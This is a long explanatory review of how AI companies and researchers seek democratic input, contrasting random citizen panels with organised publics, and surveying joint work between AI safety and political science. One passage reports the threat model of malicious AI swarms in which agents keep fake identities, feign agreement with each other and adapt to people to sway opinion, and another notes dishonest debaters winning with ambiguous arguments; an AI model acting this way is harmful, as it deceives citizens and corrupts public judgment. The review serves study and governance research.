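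Their first complaint is that a mini-public asks its members to set aside their interests and look for the common good, while real democracy consists largely of organised groups competing for power and money. People mostly form their opinions inside families, churches, unions and parties, not by reasoning alone from first principles. These groups also give them a reason to accept defeat. Adam Przeworski argued that losing parties accept election results because they expect to bargain or compete again. A randomly selected panel disbands after a few weekends, so the losing side has nobody left to bargain with.

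The second complaint is about who holds power. In its call for proposals, OpenAI chose the questions and could ignore the answers. It asked the public about matters that AI companies find troublesome, such as how to represent disputed views. As Farrell points out, it did not ask who should decide on the release of a new model or who should get the money.

#### Pitkin's map

Farrell uses Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) to explain why engineers find mini-publics attractive. Pitkin examined descriptive representation, in which an assembly represents a country by resembling it. In 1789 the French politician Mirabeau compared such an assembly to a map drawn to scale. Like a map, the assembly has to leave things out, so somebody must decide which features count. A panel that matches the population by age and income may match it badly by religion or occupation.

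Pitkin saw a deeper limitation in that a map gives information about a territory but cannot act on its behalf. Someone who represents others in the fuller sense has their authority to make commitments and must answer to them later. Resemblance alone provides "neither authorization nor accountability". If a panel of 1,000 people tells OpenAI how to treat disputed views, the rest of the public did not appoint its members and cannot question them or vote them out.

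Engineers work every day with samples and compressed files, which keep the main features of something larger but lose some detail. A mini-public looks similar, so improving democracy starts to resemble a technical problem of reducing error. The idea also suits a company that wants some democratic legitimacy for its hardest decisions without giving up control. Farrell doesn't accuse the researchers of cynicism and describes many as sincere people who struggle to get resources for work that earns their employers nothing. Farrell calls this explanation of the appeal of mini-publics speculative, and no survey of engineers seems to have tested it.

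Under OpenAI's new Spec, the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. By Pitkin's argument, the same caution applies to the public, because even an accurate estimate of what citizens would say after careful thought is not a decision by those citizens.

#### How Americans agreed on who gets a kidney

Farrell and Han's alternative starts from what the philosopher John Dewey called a public, the people who are affected by a problem and organise to address it. Their best example comes from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022), about the algorithm that decides which patients in the United States receive donated kidneys. Far more people need a kidney than can get one, so the algorithm's weights help determine who lives.

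Doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate over how to allocate donated kidneys. One early plan relied heavily on how many extra years of life a transplant would give each patient. It would have gained more years of life from scarce kidneys, but moved many older patients down the list. Patients and donors' families joined the debate, and disagreed with the experts and with each other about what was fair. The debate lasted a decade. Under the system that began in 2014, the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the fifth of adult patients likely to live longest. For most other patients, waiting time counts heavily. It runs from the start of dialysis, so patients whose doctors put them on the list late now get credit for their earlier years on dialysis.

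Hardly anyone got everything they wanted, but most participants could accept the result because they had dealt with each other for years, had seen their objections change the formula, and would be there to complain if it worked badly.

In social choice terms, the kidney debate changed the options as well as the votes. The final compromise was not one of the options when the debate began. A survey that asks people to rank four prepared answers cannot produce a new option like this.

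The example has limits as a guide to AI. Kidney patients share an urgent problem and have doctors and associations to speak for them, while the users of a chatbot may have little in common. A decade is too long when companies replace their models every few months. Organised publics can leave out people who lack the time or money to organise. They can also turn against democracy, as Farrell and Han admit, citing civic groups that helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany.

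### What defenders of mini-publics reply

Hélène Landemore, whose definition of an elite Cremer and Kemp borrowed, is the best-known defender of sortition among the theorists Farrell and Han criticise. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that elections have their own problem with power, because they favour candidates who are confident, well connected and able to raise money, whereas a lottery gives a shy cleaner the same chance as a lawyer. On this view, random selection is a way to keep organised interests from winning every time. She also expects a group with varied experience to solve problems better than a group of similar experts.

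Landemore argues that voters or a legislature can give an assembly authority by establishing it in law, and she would combine assemblies with referendums and a right for citizens to put proposals forward. In Ireland in 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens recommended relaxing the country's near-total ban on abortion, an issue that politicians had avoided for years. A parliamentary committee took up the question, parties and campaigners argued over it, and in 2018 voters approved the change by 66% to 34%. The assembly helped to settle the issue, and the referendum gave the decision the authority that the assembly lacked.

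This case also supports Farrell and Han, because parties and campaigns turned the recommendation into law. In France, President Macron kept control over what happened to the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens. He promised to pass them on "without filter", then immediately rejected three, and his government weakened many others. The assembly's defenders can fairly blame Macron rather than the assembly, but Farrell and Han want people to ask questions such as whether a powerful person will keep such a promise.

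The framework by Ovadya and colleagues deals with part of Farrell and Han's objection, though it was not written in answer to them. They do not treat advice as enough, and they want to expose organisations that claim to act more democratically than they do. They also recognise ordinary politics, since their checklist covers whether a process includes input from powerful stakeholders, whose incentives can determine whether a decision lasts. They favour deliberation partly because it works for populations of any size, including the whole world, which has no parties or elections of its own. An American organisation for kidney patients could reach a settlement for the United States, but a chatbot's rules apply in countries whose citizens have never organised together.

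They also reply to people who see no need for public processes because users or governments could decide instead. They say that letting each user decide is right for most choices but not for ones with large effects on other people, and that switching between AI systems is often difficult. They say that government regulation is necessary but slow, and that some governments are themselves undemocratic. They expect companies to gain trust in return for sharing power, and argue that this would cost less than a forced break-up. The last claim is the weakest, since OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted hundreds of millions of users while keeping nearly all the power. Several of the paper's co-authors, including Konya, work for organisations that promote or provide such processes. Bakker, who helped to build the Habermas Machine and now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is also a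 co-author.

### Combining organised groups with a random panel

In the experiments, people with no technical training produced usable principles within weeks, and a model trained on those principles was no less capable than the company's own model. These results support the defenders of public participation and count against the view that only experts can decide how an AI behaves.

The high levels of agreement deserve less confidence, because the methods favored agreement. Konya's software searched for common ground, Polis gave more weight to statements that every group liked, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences that its participants shared. Anthropic's participants split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, and the researchers left such statements out of the public constitution. That was reasonable in a first trial, but it excluded one of the oldest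 disputes in politics. The public may appear to agree broadly with AI companies only because the researchers set aside the subjects on which the two disagree.

The objection about power still stands, because in all of these experiments the company or the researchers chose the subject, and nobody had to follow the result. Farrell and Han put some of the blame on their own field, political science. They think engineers wish away the mess of politics, while political scientists prefer studying problems to solving them. If they are right, neither group is likely to design a better process alone.

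A better process could combine organised groups, which know what to ask and stay around to check the result, with a random panel, which can speak for people who belong to no group. For the rule on an agent's side effects, consumer associations, unions, small businesses and disability organisations could propose wording and argue for it in public. A random panel could then question them and choose the text. The company would have to adopt that text or publish its reasons for a veto within a fixed time, which would be L2. The organisations could then test the next model and complain if it does not follow the rule. The people who voted for Anthropic's principle on disability in 2023 had no further role, whereas a disability organisation could still be checking every new version of Claude.

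None of this needs new technology, and at the prices Konya's team reported, the panel would cost a large AI company almost nothing. Following the panel's decisions could be expensive, though, and so far no company has let the public decide a question whose answer might delay a release or reduce its revenue.

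## Joint papers, workshops and research programmes

AI safety researchers have been asking social scientists for help since at least 2019. At first they wanted experts on how individuals judge arguments, and they set aside the political question of whose judgment should count. Later joint work addresses democracy directly, but few of its authors have been political scientists, and much of it proposes research that others might do.

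### The call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell worked at OpenAI when they wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). An AI system that learns from people's judgments can inherit their mistakes and prejudices, and people struggle to judge answers in fields they know nothing about. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person reads the argument and picks the winner. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, the judge may reach a correct answer they could not have found alone. But a prejudiced judge may pick whichever system confirms the prejudice.

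AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people debated instead. In one informal trial, two debaters looked at a photograph and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog, and one of them had to lie. The judge could not see the photograph, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. Irving and Askell invited social scientists mainly because most machine learning researchers have little training in designing such experiments.

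Irving and Askell mention political science once, in a list of useful fields. They wrote about aligning AI with one person's values because that was hard enough, though they thought the problem of groups mattered too. They also hoped that when people disagree, an AI could usually do nothing until those people had deliberated further. Waiting is sensible before an irreversible step, but in politics delay usually helps whoever benefits from the current arrangement. For example, if a benefits office waits for citizens to agree on a rule, claimants go unpaid.

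They did borrow one idea that political theorists know well. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority judges better than its members. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of being right, and the judges make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of 11 judges is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right about 25% of the time. If all the judges copy the same source, adding more judges doesn't make the majority more accurate.

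The invitation led to some useful research. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, a companion post on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell announced that the company was hiring social scientists. They also met regularly with outside scholars, including Federica Carugati, who studies the political institutions of ancient Athens. In OpenAI's later experiments, dishonest human debaters could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find, according to *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers have since designed forms of debate meant to prevent this.

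By October 2025 Irving was AISI's chief scientist, and the agenda builds on the questions from 2019. It treats representative democracy as a special case of the same problem, in which less expert people supervise more expert ones. Political scientists have studied for decades how voters and legislators control officials who know more than they do, so the two fields could cooperate on this problem. But AISI assumes someone could in theory establish how good each answer is. When voters disagree about what a good result would be, as they often do, there is no right answer to check the judges against.

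### Who wrote the joint papers

Four later papers deal with democracy or with society at large. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 draft by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, reviews AI's possible effects on voters' knowledge, on procedures such as elections, and on democratic principles. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2025 as *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2024), by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, proposes 15 lines of research that treat AI as part of a wider system of people and institutions. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of influence campaigns in which thousands of AI agents work together. *Science* published the final version in January 2026. The fourth paper is the one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues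 on seven threats to institutions.

| Paper | Authors | In a political science department | Where many of the others work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summerfield and colleagues | 23 | 2 | Other parts of universities (9), nonprofits (5) |
| Curtis and colleagues | 14 | None apparent | Nonprofits (8), universities (6) |
| Schroeder and colleagues | 22 | 1 | Computing, engineering and mathematics (7), psychology (6) |
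| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 28 | None listed | AI and computing (21) |

Only 3 of the 87 places on these lists, or about 3%, belong to people in political science departments. They are Lisa Argyle of Brigham Young University, Hélène Landemore of Yale, and David Garcia of Konstanz, who trained in computer science. (The 87 places belong to 84 people, since Christopher Summerfield, Aviv Ovadya and Audrey Tang each signed two of the papers.)

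Departments are a rough guide to discipline, because two of the papers list institutions without departments, and policy schools and think tanks employ people with degrees in political science. The lists may also understate AI companies' involvement. Three of Summerfield's co-authors worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and four more signed as independent contributors, including Michiel Bakker and Michael Henry Tessler, who had built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind.

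### What each field contributed

The review by Summerfield and colleagues is a good example of what the fields can do together. Political scientists had found that American partisans hold very inaccurate beliefs about each other. Republicans thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was 6%. Democrats thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when 2% did. Computer scientists had found that language models tend to produce caricatures of social groups. Together, the findings suggest that chatbots could make these misperceptions worse.

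The review also describes an experiment that Argyle led with other political scientists and computer scientists. A language model suggested less hostile wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations that followed got better ratings and showed more respect for an opponent's right to disagree.

The paper on swarms starts with Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome some of the limits of that campaign, which relied on human operators. The agents in a swarm would keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different words, and adapt to people's responses with little supervision. They could join many communities and pretend to agree with each other.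 Citizens who copied the swarm would lose the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, and 101 of them would be no more likely to be right than one.

A political scientist might instead argue that if most people never saw the Russian posts because they don't follow political accounts, a swarm would face the same obstacle, at least until its accounts learned to befriend people through other subjects, such as football. Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions conditional. They want platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging which posts are true, and they suggest barring uncooperative platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They recognise that politicians who benefit from disinformation may not want to restrict it, and that a government could use such rules to punish platforms it dislikes.

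*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier work to Africa. Its 15 authors include Philipp Lutscher, a political scientist who studies digital repression. Only one author lists an African institution, Makerere University in Uganda.

Researchers who borrow from political science without working with political scientists may not know which ideas the discipline has abandoned. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use a 1960s model of government as a loop. Later political scientists criticised such models for treating the state as a machine that processes citizens' demands and overlooking the interests of officials and parties. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do acknowledge that organised and wealthy groups have long had better access to government. A co-author from political science would probably also have asked whether officials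 might welcome a flood of comments because it gives them an excuse to ignore everyone.

Curtis and colleagues built their agenda mostly on conversations at a 2023 workshop held by CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley. They left out ideas that few participants supported, and ideas that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. These omissions made sense for a research agenda, but they removed much of what a political scientist would consider central to the subject. They kept a proposal for experiments on public deliberation, and warned that without "real power" such exercises could become "democracy washing".

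### Workshops and programmes

The programme on AI and democratic freedoms at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, probably drew more on political science than any other. The philosopher Seth Lazar helped to lead it. It published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology, which became a standard reference for people who doubt that AI will transform society quickly. It also published the essay in which Farrell and Han criticise AI researchers' enthusiasm for mini-publics. Neither essay was meant as a statement of consensus.

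The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It mainly tries to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, though political scientists can also take part.

In July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and the Foresight Institute held a workshop in Seoul, with support from the Future of Life Institute. According to CAIF's *Supercooperation* (2026), roughly fifty people came, including staff of AI companies, developers of tools for public deliberation, and people who work to protect democratic institutions. The organisers scheduled it alongside a machine learning conference, which was more convenient for computer scientists than for political scientists.

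One of the projects in Seoul was an assembly of fifty randomly chosen residents on climate policy, run by Euiyoung Kim, a political scientist at Seoul National University. Other citizens sent in their opinions online, and AI helped them write clearly and summarised their opinions for the assembly. CAIF also describes Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses a chatbot to turn citizens' problems into policy proposals. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. It takes no position on divisive issues and puts them to a direct vote instead.

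At the end of the workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements. They agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they are exposed to real political incentives. This result is notable because some of the participants build such tools, but a poll of 57 people at one event is weak evidence about whether the tools will fail.

The British government funds a more technical programme, Safeguarded AI, through its research agency ARIA. It aims to build AI systems that engineers can mathematically check for safety, which requires a precise statement of what counts as safe. For an AI system that manages a power grid, a specification might allow one large blackout every ten years, but somebody has to decide whether a blackout at a hospital counts the same as one at a shopping centre. Ovadya's organisation designs deliberative processes for such decisions, according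 to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* page, and also develops ways to make the governance of AI organisations democratically accountable. Few other safety programmes have given public deliberation a specific role in a technical design. No finished specification from this work seems to be public yet.

AISI's Alignment Project is meant to bring new fields into alignment research. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI reports that the programme has £27 million from governments, foundations and companies, and that it chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. AISI names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science as fields involved. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, will study how to design incentives around AI systems, and what those systems should remember or forget. Political scientists may be among the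 other recipients, but AISI does not mention political science.

Irving's keynote at a conference for the project, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, helps explain the choice of fields. He argued that nobody yet knows whether alignment is a security problem, with the AI as an adversary, or a search for training that reliably produces good behaviour. Mathematicians and economists can help in either case, but it's less obvious how someone who studies legislatures would help.

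Social scientists have started to host their own meetings. The London School of Economics holds an annual Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences and publishes an accompanying report, according to LSE's *AI policy experts join DSI*.

### Political scientists on the staff

Some political scientists have moved into AI companies and safety institutes. Allan Dafoe, who helped found the field of AI governance research, went on to lead work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who wrote an Oxford doctorate on the politics of emerging technologies, became AISI's chief technology officer. In 2026 Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice with a doctorate in political science, as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. He is in charge of policy and government relations, so he will probably spend more time representing the company to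 governments than studying its effects on democracy.

Anthropic also employs social scientists, economists and engineers at the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist and one of Summerfield's co-authors, leads the institute's work on AI and the rule of law. The other two founding hires Anthropic named are economists. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) chose Aaron Frank, a computational social scientist formerly at RAND, to direct research at its new Frontier Security Institute.

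AISI was recruiting in 2026 for teams on human influence and societal impacts, and political scientists would be useful on both. None of these employers seems to publish a count of its staff by discipline, but the known examples suggest that companies and institutes hire political scientists mainly for governance, security and government relations, and rarely to study voters, parties or courts.

### Papers, experiments, tools and laws

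An agenda paper costs little and can reach many readers, but it is hard to show that one has changed anything. At best it leads to an experiment. Summerfield, Kobi Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt, who co-wrote the 2024 review, later helped to run the large British experiment on persuasion by chatbots. The review had found three studies comparing personalised political messages with generic ones, none of which detected a significant difference. The British experiment was big enough to detect a very small difference.

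The researchers might have run the experiment without the review. Still, it is probably the best example of joint work producing new knowledge. AISI staff and a political scientist worked on a clear question that both fields wanted to answer. Experiments also have the advantage that researchers can repeat them with newer models, which matters because the review's judgment that AI was roughly as persuasive as people is already out of date.

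In Singapore, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, which creates an AI agent that learns a user's views and argues for them in online deliberations. The user can read what the agent said and correct it. CAIF reports that the petition site Change.org has since hired the team. The hiring shows that the tool is in demand, but not that groups who use it make better decisions.

Policy changes are the rarest result. The best candidate is from Taiwan, where Audrey Tang was digital minister. In March 2024 the ministry invited people at random by text message, and about 450 citizens met online to discuss fraudulent advertising. They used a platform developed at Stanford, and AI helped to summarise the discussion. A few months later, parliament passed a law that made platforms verify who pays for advertisements. Public anger about fraud might have produced a similar law anyway, but the ministry,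 unlike most workshop organisers, could act on what the citizens said.

### Objections to working together

Organisers can overestimate a meeting's influence. They can easily count participants and votes, but those numbers don't show whether a company trained a model differently or an agency changed a rule. The conversations that Irving and Askell began in 2019, however, were still shaping AISI's research questions six years later. Organisers could learn more by asking participants after a year which decisions they had made differently, and then checking with the people affected.

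Company money may also narrow the debate. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business are among the other backers. There is no sign that any of them has suppressed a result, but influence can also work through habits of thought. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he underrated independent safety research when he left DeepMind, and he partly blames his "AI lab blinders". Researchers who depend on companies may similarly come to see some political questions as unrealistic, such as whether a company should be allowed to make a decision at all.

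Refusing company money would solve only part of the problem, because companies also control the models and much of the data. People who spoke to Shevin, Born and Kirby said that companies' own data dominate research on AI and jobs, and they wanted independent measurement. A fund could take company money and still let outsiders choose the projects, including ones that criticise the donors.

Another objection is that the two fields should not be under pressure to agree. Curtis and colleagues dropped the least popular proposals, and Team Mirai avoids taking sides on divisive issues. If AI safety researchers and political scientists work this way, they will probably endorse transparency and testing and never argue about whether an AI takeover or an elected autocrat is the more urgent danger.

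AI safety researchers and political scientists could instead try adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 22 people who disagreed about existential risk from AI, and published the results in 2024. Philip Tetlock, whose work on forecasting had inspired Irving and Askell's search for good judges, was one of the researchers. After weeks of discussion, the group more worried about AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Hardly anyone changed their mind, but the participants identified events by 2030 that would change the two groups' estimates. AI safety researchers and political scientists could do the same for democracy by recording now what each side expects from the 2028 American election and which results would count against its view.
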